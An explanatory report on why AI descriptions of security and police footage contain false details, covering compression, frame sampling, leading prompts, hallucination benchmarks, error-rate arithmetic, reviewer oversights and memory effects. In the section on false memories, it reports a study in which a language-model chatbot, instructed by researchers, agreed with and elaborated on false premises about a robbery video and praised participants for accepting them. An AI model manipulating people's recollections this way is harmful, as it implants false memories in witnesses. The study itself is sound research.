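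Enlarging the picture only duplicates or blends existing pixels, so it adds no detail. Sharpening may make a blurred edge look crisper, but it can't recover detail the camera didn't record.

### Compression and movement

Cameras compress video to save storage and bandwidth. Common formats keep a brightness value for every pixel but only one colour value for each block of four. At 23 metres, the jacket's colour depends on a grid of about 11 by 15 colour values, and the colour of a thin object merges with that of the clothes behind it. Compression also copies parts of many frames from neighbouring ones, so a still from the clip can contain areas the camera did not record at that instant. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Forensic Video Analysis* (2024) includes methods for distinguishing new pixels from copied ones.

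The damage can look like real detail. The UK government's *Forensic Image Comparison and Interpretation Evidence* (2016), guidance for prosecutors and investigators that the government archived in 2020, shows a number plate about seven metres from an ordinary security camera. Some of the characters are so distorted that a reader could mistake them for others. *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (2025) reports that VLMs understood images less well as compression increased, although models that did better on the originals mostly handled compression better.

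Movement causes further loss, especially at night, when a camera may keep its shutter open longer to collect enough light. If the figure swings his arm at two metres per second while the shutter is open for a thirtieth of a second, his hand moves almost 7 cm, or about six pixels at 10.8 metres from the camera. A crowbar two pixels thick, swung sideways in that hand, would smear over this distance and keep only about 30 per cent of its contrast with the background. In daylight, with a shutter time of a five-hundredth of a second, the smear would be less than half a pixel.

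### Moments between the frames

A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, but a description service may send the model only a few of them. Suppose it takes one still every two seconds and the decisive action lasts half a second. If the timing of the stills is unrelated to the action, the chance that a still shows it is 0.5 divided by 2, or 25 per cent.

In the car park, one still might show the man walking towards a crowbar on the ground, and in the next his legs might hide that part of the ground. A model might connect the two with "He picks up a crowbar", when the missing frames may show him walking past it. The same problem arises in a workplace accident file if one still shows a worker beside a forklift and the next shows the worker on the floor. The stills don't show whether the forklift hit the worker or the worker slipped, so either description would be a guess.

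Software can use more sophisticated methods than taking stills at fixed intervals. Google's camera software selects keyframes on the device, but Akella does not explain how it chooses them. Selecting for sharp pictures would tend to discard fast movements, and selecting for faces would discard moments when people turn away.

A writer at 9to5Google who tried Google's service on his home cameras in 2025 found mistakes that gaps between stills could have caused. In one description, he was loading a bicycle into a car. The object was a disc golf cart, and he did not move it out of the car in that clip. In another, his wife taking out the rubbish was described as someone delivering a package to the porch. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the model received too few stills or misread the ones it had.

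### What the prompt supplies

The prompt can introduce details that are not in the footage. "Describe the weapon the man is holding" presupposes a weapon. The model can reject that premise, but an answer that begins "The weapon is" will probably go on to name one. "Describe what, if anything, is in the man's hands" allows the answer "nothing visible". In tests by Asadi and colleagues, even an instruction to rely on the visual evidence made mirages more common, possibly because it implies that there is some.

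*MonoIR-RS* suggests that asking a model for evidence can prompt it to make unsupported claims. After special training, the six models made unsupported physical claims, such as naming a heat source, in 0.07 per cent of ordinary captions. The rate rose to 19.87 per cent when the researchers asked about the visual evidence for an answer. They counted these claims by searching for keywords, so the rates are approximate, but the difference is too large to come from a few wrongly counted words.

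Choosing an incident type beforehand has an effect similar to asking a leading question. If a form passes the word "burglary" to the model, the model is more likely to write "crowbar", whatever the man in the footage is carrying. Draft One, which works from audio, already takes such fields as input. A tool that analyses images could do the same, and its prompt could also include a camera name such as "theft hotspot 2".

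A VLM can read text in the scene, such as a van's lettering or a slogan on a shirt, so a man in a jacket with "SECURITY" on the back may enter the log as a security guard. It can also read the date and camera name that many systems print on the picture. Research from 2025 and 2026 has generally found that many VLMs give text too much weight when it conflicts with the picture. The size of the effect varies between models and tasks, and most of the tests used ordinary images rather than security footage.

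Background information can bias human analysts too, and forensic guidance addresses this partly by setting the order of work. SWGDE tells analysts to take care with information that could bias them. The UK guidance has experts examine the disputed picture by itself before they compare it with a picture of a known person. A camera system could likewise request a neutral description before it sends the AI model the incident type.

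### What the cloud service adds

A provider may shrink each frame before the encoder processes it, because larger pictures need more computation. LLaVA-1.5, for example, accepts pictures 336 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole 1,920-pixel frame to that width would reduce the jacket at 10.8 metres from 47 by 66 pixels to about 8 by 12, smaller than one of the encoder's patches, and the crowbar's thickness to a third of a pixel.

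Many newer models accept larger pictures or divide them into tiles, so they often lose less detail. But a later examiner does not know how much was lost. If they open the original recording at full size, they may see a man with an umbrella and conclude that the model misread a clear picture, when it had received a blurred one.

A log entry also becomes harder to check once the provider withdraws the model that wrote it. Suppose a dispute over the August log entry reaches a court the following spring, and the provider has withdrawn the August model in the meantime. The examiner can run the clip only through its successor. If the new description doesn't include a crowbar, the old model may still have been right, and if it does include one, both models may have made the same mistake. Some providers let developers select a fixed version of a model. This helps while that version remains available,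 but the provider may still change the hidden instructions or the way it prepares pictures.

The output can vary even when nothing has changed, because many services choose each word partly at random. In the infrared version of the jacket example, the four continuations have probabilities of 30, 25, 20 and 25 per cent. The chance that two runs make the same choice is the sum of the squares of these probabilities:

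0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.25² ≈ 0.26

The two runs would therefore agree on this one word only about a quarter of the time. The 9to5Google writer noticed that the AI sometimes described his blue car as grey, and that it began calling a leaf blower a rake halfway through one event. These descriptions did not come from repeated runs of the same clip, so changes in light or camera angle could also explain the differences.

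Software can avoid the random choice by always taking the most probable word, a setting called greedy decoding. In a cloud service, small differences may remain. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long addition depends slightly on the order of the terms, and this order can change when the service processes a request together with those of other customers. When two words are almost tied, the rounding can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the description may then differ too. Repeatable output can also be wrong, since a greedy model may write "red" every time even when that is the wrong color.

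Finally, the service may delete the frames and the prompt soon after answering, or never store them together. If the text of a Google alert is replaced, an owner who acted on the first version may later find only the new one.

### What to store

To find out whether a description is false, an examiner needs only the source footage and the text. Finding out why the model produced it, or whether it would do so again, takes more:

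| Item to store | What an examiner cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Source footage and its hash | Compare the description with the recording and detect changes to the file |
| The exact frames sent, after any resizing, with their position in the clip | Distinguish a skipped moment or lost detail from a mistake by the model |
| The full prompt, including hidden instructions and text from other fields | Find out whether a word such as "weapon" came from the question |
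| The exact model version | Run the same model, or establish that it is no longer available |
| The settings, including randomness, length limit and image size | Repeat the run under the same conditions |
| The raw output | Separate the model's words from later edits |
| The time of the request and any error messages | Match the description to a version of the service and detect a failed upload, after which a model may describe an image it never received |

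A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code almost certainly changes too. SWGDE recommends calculating hashes for both the original and the working copy and comparing them. A hash can't show that the file was genuine to begin with, so the system should calculate it as early as possible.

The frames need to be stored even when the video is. Different players can extract slightly different images from the same file, and nobody can work out later which frames the service chose if it did not record them.

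Much of this list follows ordinary forensic practice. SWGDE tells analysts to record the order and settings of each processing step so that others can reproduce it, to consider archiving old software versions, and to download evidence from cloud storage immediately. But its recommendations are for forensic analysts preparing evidence for court, and they usually wouldn't cover an ordinary security log. They also exclude footage used only as an investigative lead, which may direct a search for evidence but cannot by itself justify action against a person. A cloud customer may also be unable to follow the whole list, because the provider may not reveal its hidden instructions or the resized frames.

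### Running the model on the premises

An owner who runs an open model on a local computer can keep a copy of it, turn off random word choice and save every frame and prompt. Nobody can withdraw the model or update it without the owner's knowledge. The equipment can be simple. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) ran two small VLMs on a single 16 GB graphics card, using greedy decoding for reproducibility. An owner who wants the same output years later should also archive the surrounding software and, if possible, keep the same type of hardware, because rounding can differ between machines.

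A local model can't recover the colour missing from infrared footage or the detail missing from a distant crowbar. It is just as susceptible to leading questions, and it will still miss the decisive second if the software skips those frames. The owner can choose to send more frames at a higher resolution, but both changes increase computing time.

Local models are often smaller than those in the cloud, and small models may lose more detail. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers the hypothesis that encoders with a fixed picture size may cope less well with blur than those that process a picture at several scales. But size alone is a poor guide to performance. In tests by Yee and colleagues, several compact open models did better than a larger commercial one at long range and in low light.

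Keeping the logs on the premises also removes an outside check. When an employer and a worker disagree about what a camera recorded, the employer may hold the only copy of the frames, the prompt and the original output, and could delete or alter them. A hash of the files stored with someone else on the day of the incident would reveal an alteration, but it could not restore a deleted file.

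## Measuring how often descriptions are wrong

An examiner who has the source footage can usually tell whether a single description is wrong. A system's overall error rate is harder to establish because it depends on what counts as an error and which pictures the testers use. The guard's log entry about the man in the red jacket has an error rate of zero on one common measure and 50 per cent on another.

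### Counting objects that are not there

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure that researchers still use, called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). One version counts objects and the other counts captions:

CHAIRᵢ = false objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one false object / all captions

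To measure how often captions mention objects that aren't in the photograph, a program picks out the object words in each caption, replaces synonyms with a standard name ("player" becomes "person") and compares the resulting names with a list of objects in the photograph. The list combines objects that people outlined in the photograph with objects that people mentioned in their own captions. With only one of these sources, the program counted too many real objects as invented.

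The captioning models of 2018 named an object that wasn't in the picture in 7.4 to 17.7 per cent of captions. Those models are long obsolete, and their scores can't be compared with those of models that write long descriptions, because they wrote only one sentence per picture. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses the same measure, CHAIR, with the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail" and a limit of 512 tokens. *H-POPE* (2024) criticises CHAIR as unstable because the score changes with the prompt and the length of the caption.

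For security records, the limited vocabulary is a bigger problem. Rohrbach and colleagues counted only the 80 kinds of object already labelled in COCO, a large photo collection. These include umbrellas, ties and baseball bats, but not jackets, crowbars or guns. In "a man in a red jacket carrying a crowbar", only "man" is checked. Since there was a man, the entry gets a perfect score even if the jacket and crowbar were invented.

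CHAIR also doesn't count omissions. A model that writes only "a person" for every picture of a person will never name a false object, however much it leaves out.

### Asking yes-or-no questions

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a test that does not depend on caption length. The model answers yes or no to questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the picture, and half are about absent ones. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes three ways to choose the absent objects: at random, from those common in the whole collection, or from those that often appear with the objects in the picture. The third, called adversarial, is the best at exposing answers that come from expectation. For example, a question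 might be about a computer mouse when the photograph shows only a keyboard.

POPE reports accuracy along with three other figures:

precision = correct "yes" answers / all "yes" answers

recall = correct "yes" answers / all questions about present objects

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 score of 67 per cent. An F1 score alone therefore gives little idea of how often a model answers "yes" about objects that aren't there.

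Many of the supposed errors on POPE are mistakes in its answer key, which also comes from COCO. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the pictures and removed ambiguous questions. Some models with top F1 scores on the old labels, including two from the InternVL2.5 family, then fell to the bottom of the ranking. *SpecLook* (2026) reports that 234 of the answers the tested system gave after a single look at the picture were wrong according to the old labels. Under the new labels, 137 of these were right and 41 concerned ambiguous questions, which leaves 56 real errors, fewer than a quarter.

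A more recent test, from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, tries to separate poor eyesight from susceptibility to suggestion. The researchers used image-generation software to create 124 scenes. In each, they placed one object that does not belong there and removed another that a viewer would expect, so a kitchen might contain a traffic cone and lack a kettle. Each scene comes with ten questions:

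- Four ask about the out-of-place object. The first is neutral, and the others begin with a claim that the object is absent, which goes from "I suspect" to "I believe" to "I am certain".
- Four ask about the removed object, also with increasing pressure.
- Two repeat the neutral question about the out-of-place object with a cropped picture, which shows it either with its immediate surroundings or almost alone.

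These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Object recognised after cropping | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5 | 90.5 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 97.6 | 80.5 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 95.2 | 82.0 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3 | 97.4 | 60.1 | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7 | 47.6 | 37.5 | 67.9 | 21.8 |

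A score of 100 in the last column would mean no errors at any level of pressure. The three commercial models at the top resist misleading prompts far better than LLaVA-1.5, on which much of the research into causes relies. They can still be misled, so the advice to keep words like "weapon" out of the prompt still holds. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely confirmed an object that was absent and more often denied one that was present.

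The published figures for the commercial models aren't fully consistent, so a difference of a point or two between them means little. Most of the pictures are artificial, although Wang and colleagues found the same trends in a small set based on 50 real photographs. A more basic limitation, which POPE shares, is that the model answers questions about a named object, whereas a camera service has it write a description without specifying which objects to mention. A model might correctly answer "no" to "Is there a crowbar?" and still include a crowbar when describing the same picture.

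### Checking every claim

The third approach starts from the finished text. A person or a program splits it into separate claims and checks each against the picture:

claim error rate = claims that the picture contradicts or does not support / all claims

The guard's entry makes four claims: there is a man, he is wearing a jacket, the jacket is red, and he is carrying a crowbar. If his hands are empty and the footage has no colour, two of the four are false details, which gives the rate of 50 per cent. But a stricter checker might split the last claim into "he is carrying something" and "it is a crowbar", which makes three errors in five, or 60 per cent. Two checkers can agree about everything in the clip and still report different rates, so a published rate needs to come with the rules used to split entries into claims.

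*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 2,170 questions about images and scores the answers in several ways. When each answer was marked right or wrong as a whole, Gemini models scored worse than GPT models because Gemini's answers were longer and had more room for errors. When the researchers checked each claim separately, they found no substantial difference. Someone who keeps incident records can use the error rate per claim to judge how far to trust a single detail, and the error rate per answer to estimate how many log entries need correcting.

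Zhou and colleagues also report separate error rates for questions about whether something existed and questions about its attributes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, answered 9.5 per cent of the existence questions and 27.8 per cent of the attribute questions incorrectly. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B had higher error rates on both, at 14.0 and 28.6 per cent. Part of the gap between the two kinds of question may exist because the attribute questions were harder. Even so, a low error rate for objects does not imply a low one for attributes such as colour.

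Software, including language models that act as judges, does most of the checking in this study, and those models can make mistakes. Like CHAIR, claim checking does not detect details that a description leaves out.

### Clothing and carried objects

Security staff use clothing colour and carried objects to search footage, and police use them to look for suspects. No published study appears to have measured how often a cloud VLM gets these details wrong in surveillance images. Several studies have measured something similar, but each differs in an important way.

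*Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models* (Shukla and Sonalkar, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 5,000 fashion images with 18 attributes each. The labels include "NA" for an attribute that does not exist or is not visible. The models reached an average F1 score of 70.8 per cent when the attribute was visible, but only 34.1 per cent at recognising that it was not. The test was for online shops, which use clear, well-lit pictures. If models have trouble noticing that a detail is missing from such pictures, they are unlikely to do better with footage of a dark car park.

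*Human-MME* (2025) labels the type and colour of people's clothing and what they do with objects. These are almost the right labels, but the pictures come from the free stock-photo sites Pexels and Pixabay. *VLM-PAR* (2025) uses pedestrian pictures from three standard collections, PA100K, PETA and Market-1501. It presents a recogniser trained to choose from a fixed list of attributes, so its scores don't indicate what a general model would write in a free description.

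The missing test would not be hard to build. The PETA and Market-1501 datasets already have labels for clothing colour. A tester could send the pictures to a cloud VLM with an ordinary request for a description, then count the colours it gets wrong. To cover night-time use, the tester would also need infrared pictures of people whose clothing colours were recorded in daylight.

### Tests on police, surveillance and dashcam footage

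The best evidence from real police video concerns officers' actions. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, July 2026) labels public body-camera recordings second by second. The recordings total 185 hours and come from police departments in Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*. Thirty-three students watched clips of one second, ten seconds or a minute and noted whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help.

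The researchers then tested 12 models, either by having them classify the action or by giving them multiple-choice questions. On one-minute clips, the most accurate models were right about 77 per cent of the time and the least accurate 11 per cent. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best, had difficulty with high-risk actions such as "Weapon Out". Some newer models may do better. The researchers did not test the specialised products that police departments buy.

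An accuracy of 77 per cent does not mean that 23 per cent of the details in a police report would be false. Some of the errors are actions the model missed, and a multiple-choice test makes a model choose an answer it might not have given unprompted. But the study shows that models can misjudge body-camera video on the points that matter most in a use-of-force case. Jihoon Chung, one of the study's two lead authors, said that even 95 per cent accuracy would not be good enough for real use.

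*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the situation of someone reading a log. Four small open models described surveillance clips in a sentence or two. A separate program without access to the video then chose the label that best fitted each description, such as "burglary" or "normal".

On UCF-Crime, a video collection with 13 kinds of unusual event plus normal scenes, the program chose the right label for 13 to 26 per cent of videos when the models described them freely. When the prompt listed the possible labels, the figure rose to between 27 and 35 per cent. The scoring was generous, because a long video that the models processed in pieces counted as correct if any one piece was correct.

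Listing the labels also raised the share of descriptions that named a wrong category, from fewer than 5 per cent with the free prompt to between 42 and 77 per cent. Much of the increase is automatic, because the second prompt requires a category in every answer. Even so, searching a log produced this way for "burglary" would return many clips without one. Adding four example pictures to the prompt had unpredictable effects. It raised the share of normal segments that the system labelled as unusual events from 22 to 69 per cent with one model, Gemma-3, and lowered it from 20 to 5 per cent with another.

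The models did much better on RWF-2000, where they only had to distinguish fights from normal scenes. They were right 82 to 86 per cent of the time, with false alarms on 8.5 to 24.5 per cent of the normal clips. Blurring faces to protect privacy raised the false-alarm rate of all four models by 2 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and none of the four models is a cloud VLM, so the numbers are at best a rough guide to how a commercial service would perform.

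Yokoi, Sasaki and Yamaguchi (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos*, describe a contest that asked for full incident reports based on dashboard camera footage. Their entry finished second of 29 with a score of 0.1498, just behind the winner's 0.1518. These scores average three measures of how closely a report resembles a reference text, so they can't be converted into a rate of false details. A false detail may even improve such a score. Rohrbach and colleagues compare two captions for a photograph of a woman on the phone. The caption that invented a bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, and the one that didn't mention a bench scored 0.54. A variant of CIDEr is one of the contest's three measures.

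Yokoi and colleagues also had three people compare pairs of reports without knowing which settings had produced them. In one pair, the evaluator rejected "a small dog walks across the road" and chose a version which added that the dog crossed from left to right in front of the car. The extra detail, when correct, makes the report more useful. But the system sometimes confused left and right, which in a collision report could shift the blame to the wrong driver.

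### What home-camera stories can tell

The best-known errors come from press reports about home cameras. Besides the brake lights mistaken for a house fire and the raccoon mistaken for a bear, To Vima reports that a corgi was described as a pig, and a woman in brown clothes sweeping her porch as a brown bear. The Houston camera's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the fire and once mentioned a tornado, which was actually a reflection in the window.

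These anecdotes don't show how often descriptions are wrong, because nobody knows how many correct alerts the same cameras sent. To Vima reports that the alerts are often accurate, and a co-founder of Wyze says that they usually are. The owner of the Houston camera loves it. It can identify a blue jay, and it once described "a man in a white shirt walking alongside a Ford-350". Ring and Blink together have more than 100 million active devices, though their parent company does not disclose how many use AI descriptions. Even a very low error rate could produce a steady supply of news stories. If only a million cameras each sent ten descriptions a day and one in 100,000 was absurd, there would be 100 absurd alerts every day.

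The stories are also a biased sample of the errors. People notice an alert about a bear in the garden and tell others about it. A description that calls a shotgun a garden tool raises no alarm, and nobody finds out unless the owner has another reason to open the clip. Omissions are even less noticeable. When a man in Maine stood in front of his Blink camera in a horror-film clown mask, the alert described a person standing on the porch and looking around but didn't mention the mask.

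### From error rates to individual records

Even a low error rate per detail adds up over a whole description. If a description contains n details and each has a chance e of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false detail is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a description contains 12 details and each has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.97¹², or 31 per cent. The 3 per cent is an assumption, since no study gives the figure for security footage. For only 5 per cent of descriptions to contain a false detail, the error rate per detail would have to be about 0.4 per cent.

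Real errors are not independent. Poor light can spoil several details at once, and a model that never received the picture may get nearly everything wrong. If all the errors fell in the same few descriptions, only 3 per cent of descriptions would contain any, but every detail in those would be wrong. If no description contained more than one error, 36 per cent would contain one. The same error rate per detail can therefore produce a few worthless records or many slightly wrong ones.

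The chance that a particular detail is true also depends on how common it is. Suppose that 5 per cent of the people who pass a camera wear red jackets, and that the model writes "red" for 90 per cent of them and for 3 per cent of everyone else. Of 2,000 people, 100 wear red, and the model describes 90 of them correctly. It also writes "red" for 57 of the other 1,900. Only 90 of the 147 jackets logged as red, or 61 per cent, are therefore really red. The model is wrong about a small share of the other jackets, but there are so many of them that these mistakes make up a large part of the reports of red.

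A likelihood ratio expresses how much the report adds to what one knew before:

likelihood ratio = chance of writing "red" if the jacket is red / chance of writing "red" if it is not

The likelihood ratio here is 0.90 / 0.03 = 30. Multiplying the odds before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds that a passer-by wears red are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, before the report and 30 to 19 after it, which is again a probability of 61 per cent.

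In infrared footage without colour information, the ratio falls to 1. The model may still write "red", perhaps for 30 per cent of people, but it does so equally often whether or not the jacket is red, and 0.30 / 0.30 = 1. The chance that the jacket is red stays at 5 per cent, exactly what it was before anyone read the log. The table shows how often a reported red jacket would really be red under different conditions:

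| Share of people in red | Likelihood ratio 30 | Likelihood ratio 5 | Likelihood ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| 5% | 61% | 21% | 5% |
| 20% | 88% | 56% | 20% |

Averaging day and night together hides this difference. If half the people pass in daylight and half under infrared, the model writes "red" for 60 per cent of those wearing red and 16.5 per cent of the others. The combined ratio is 3.6, which understates the value of the daytime reports and greatly overstates the value of the night-time ones. Testers should therefore report day and night figures separately, and an organisation that wants figures for its own cameras has to check its own records.

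Benschop and colleagues' results allow the same calculation for fights. Gemma-3 had an accuracy of 86.25 per cent, with fights and normal scenes weighted equally, and a false-alarm rate of 20.5 per cent, so it recognised 93 per cent of the fights. Its likelihood ratio is 0.93 / 0.205, or about 4.5. On a camera where one clip in 100 shows a fight, only about 4 per cent of the reported fights would be real. Clips of an empty car park may cause fewer false alarms than the test clips did, which would raise the share.

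## How false details get past reviewers and spread

Police forces and software companies respond to error rates like these by saying that a person checks the text before it becomes a record. In the car park case, that person is the guard, who could open the clip and delete the crowbar. But experiments suggest that reviewers often leave false details in, and people who never see the clip then read them in the record.

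### What officers and supervisors miss

The Carnegie Mellon University project that recorded the invented refusal of medical care also tested reviewers. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, written by the project's organiser, researchers gave experienced police officers prewritten reports to correct. The reports contained hallucinations, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of these problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. This is the same kind of error as the guard's crowbar, and it could affect how prosecutors charge the suspect.

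The result shows that experienced officers can overlook an invented weapon, but not how often they do. The memo doesn't give the number of officers or the share of errors they missed, and the project doesn't appear to have published these figures elsewhere. The memo also doesn't say what the officers had to compare the reports with, which matters because nobody can tell from the text alone that a plausible knife was invented. The officers had no training in editing machine-written text, and they worked in a university exercise.

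In many departments, a supervisor then reads the report. Adams et al. gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 reviewers ranked sergeant or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One, which works from audio. The reviewers did not know which 20, and guessed no better than chance. They still rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by a margin that would move a report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

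Experienced police managers rated AI-assisted reports as less complete than the other reports, but approved about 22 per cent of each group. The managers' decisions suggest that AI writing can get past them, contrary to the ACLU's conclusion that it does not fool them, because the lower ratings did not lead them to approve AI-assisted reports less often.

The accuracy result is also less certain than it sounds. The reviewers rated the reports without checking them against footage, so the study shows only that the AI-assisted reports seemed less accurate. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 4 per cent of the time (p = 0.038). But the study compared six qualities, and six independent tests have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one result below the usual 5 per cent threshold even if there are no real differences. All six estimates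 pointed the same way, which would happen by chance only 3 per cent of the time if the ratings were independent. They probably aren't, since a reviewer who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down on several qualities.

### Why careful people stop checking

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, probably explains some of these misses. In an experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Students who worked without help responded to 97 per cent of the critical events. Others had an automated aid that usually alerted them to these events. When it failed to alert them, they responded to only 59 per cent, although their instruments showed the same information. Some also followed alerts that the instruments contradicted.

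In the car park example, a guard could make either mistake by overlooking a second person because the description doesn't mention one, or by accepting the crowbar because the description mentions it. The exact percentages can't be applied to a security office, but the students had the correct information in front of them, and a guard who reads only the log does not.

People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

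Checking sentences differs from searching pictures, but if the same pattern holds, a better model helps less than its error rate suggests. Suppose a new model reduces the share of false details from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If reviewers miss 16 per cent of the old model's errors, they let through 1.6 false details per 100 details. If they miss 30 per cent of the new model's errors, they let through 0.3. The number of false details in the records falls to about a fifth of what it was, whereas it would fall to a tenth if reviewers missed the same share of errors with both models.

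Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, expects something similar in practice. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* covers a talk in which he warned that an officer may check every detail of the first few drafts against notes and recordings, but after dozens of seemingly accurate ones may no longer read closely enough to catch an invented fact. He offered no measurements to support this prediction. Planting errors in drafts would be one way to test it.

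### The frog and the threat

Reviewers can easily catch an error that is obvious to any reader, as in the audio-based draft in which a Heber City officer "became a frog". Sergeant Rick Keel told the television station FOX 13 that this was when the department "learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports", according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026).

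Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*, describe a more worrying error, which Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Draft One, again working from audio, wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. The officer who reviewed the recording said that the woman had told police there were "no threats or anything like that". The officer was testing the software on a past case, so had a reason to compare the draft with the recording. An officer rushing to finish reports before the end of a shift might not have done so.

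A reviewer can check a sentence against general knowledge, personal memory or the source footage. General knowledge takes no effort to apply and is enough to rule out the frog. It can't rule out the threat, because people with hidden guns do sometimes threaten others. Memory might help an officer who was there and heard the woman's answer, but the guard who reads the log in the morning wasn't in the car park that night, so he can only check the log against the clip.

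Language models generate words that are likely in context, so their false details tend to be ones the reader would also expect, which makes them harder to catch. The model adds the crowbar because it fits a description of a man between parked cars at night, and reviewers miss it for the same reason.

Even a reviewer who was present can't always check a draft from memory. Fortune (2024) quotes a police sergeant in Oklahoma City who called an AI draft based on his body camera's audio "100% accurate". The draft included the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned but the sergeant did not remember hearing. The article presents this as an advantage, and it was one if the colour was right, but the sergeant would have had no more reason to object to a wrong colour.

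Small errors can also harm the officer who signs the report. The Federation of American Scientists memo quotes a warning from prosecutors in King County, Washington, about an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The memo doesn't specify whether that tool worked from audio or typed notes. Defence lawyers can bring up such an error every time the officer testifies, even if it had no bearing on the original case. ABC15 reports that at least one court commissioner in Arizona has given an AI-assisted arrest narrative less weight because he could not tell how much of it the software had written.

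### How a detail enters memory

Suppose the guard watched the figure on a monitor that night and read the log the next morning. A week later, he tells the police that he saw a crowbar. He may sincerely remember seeing one, although the crowbar came from the log.

Psychologists have studied this, the misinformation effect, since the 1970s. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a chatbot. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop. Three groups then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false premise. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The first group filled in a questionnaire, the second answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third talked to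 a language-model chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them. A fourth group, the control, saw no misleading questions.

The researchers then tested everyone's memory, and did so again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people remembered as real:

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
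| Questionnaire | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The language-model chatbot led to more than three times as many false memories as the control on the first day. A week later, the ratio had fallen to 1.8 because the control group had acquired false memories too. People who had talked to the chatbot were also more confident in their false memories than the control group at both points.

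The experiment is relevant here because participants watched real camera footage, but the researchers wrote the false details. The chatbot also praised participants for their attention to detail when they accepted a false detail. A police report or security log contains no such praise, so it may have a weaker effect.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report about it. Some of these reports contained misinformation, which impaired people's memory of the incident and changed how they perceived it. Both effects were greatest among participants who identified strongly with the police.

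The researchers tried two safeguards, asking people to look for errors and showing them the body-camera footage. They call these "largely effective" in the journal abstract but describe the protection as partial in the abstract for a conference poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Watching the footage still seems worthwhile for both witnesses and reviewers. The participants first learned about the incident by reading, so the study can't show how well an officer's first-hand memory would resist errors in the same report.

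People may also forget which words were their own. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested this with text. Participants came up with ideas and then elaborated on them, with or without AI. When they did both stages without AI, they correctly remembered the source of an idea 92.4 per cent of the time. When they used AI for only one stage, the figure fell to 64.0 per cent in one arrangement and 37.7 per cent in the other. An officer who edits an AI draft also mixes their own work with the software's. If a lawyer asks months later whether "crowbar" was the officer's word or the software's, the officer may give a sincere but wrong answer.

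### Search results, alerts and wanted descriptions

When software searches written descriptions, a false detail can also affect people who have nothing to do with the incident. Suppose 40 people walk past the night-mode camera in a week, none of them in red. Because the footage has no colour, the model guesses, and it writes "red jacket" for 30 per cent of them. A search for "red jacket" then returns 12 clips. The guard might conclude that the man with the crowbar had been watching the car park for days, when the clips show up to 12 different people.

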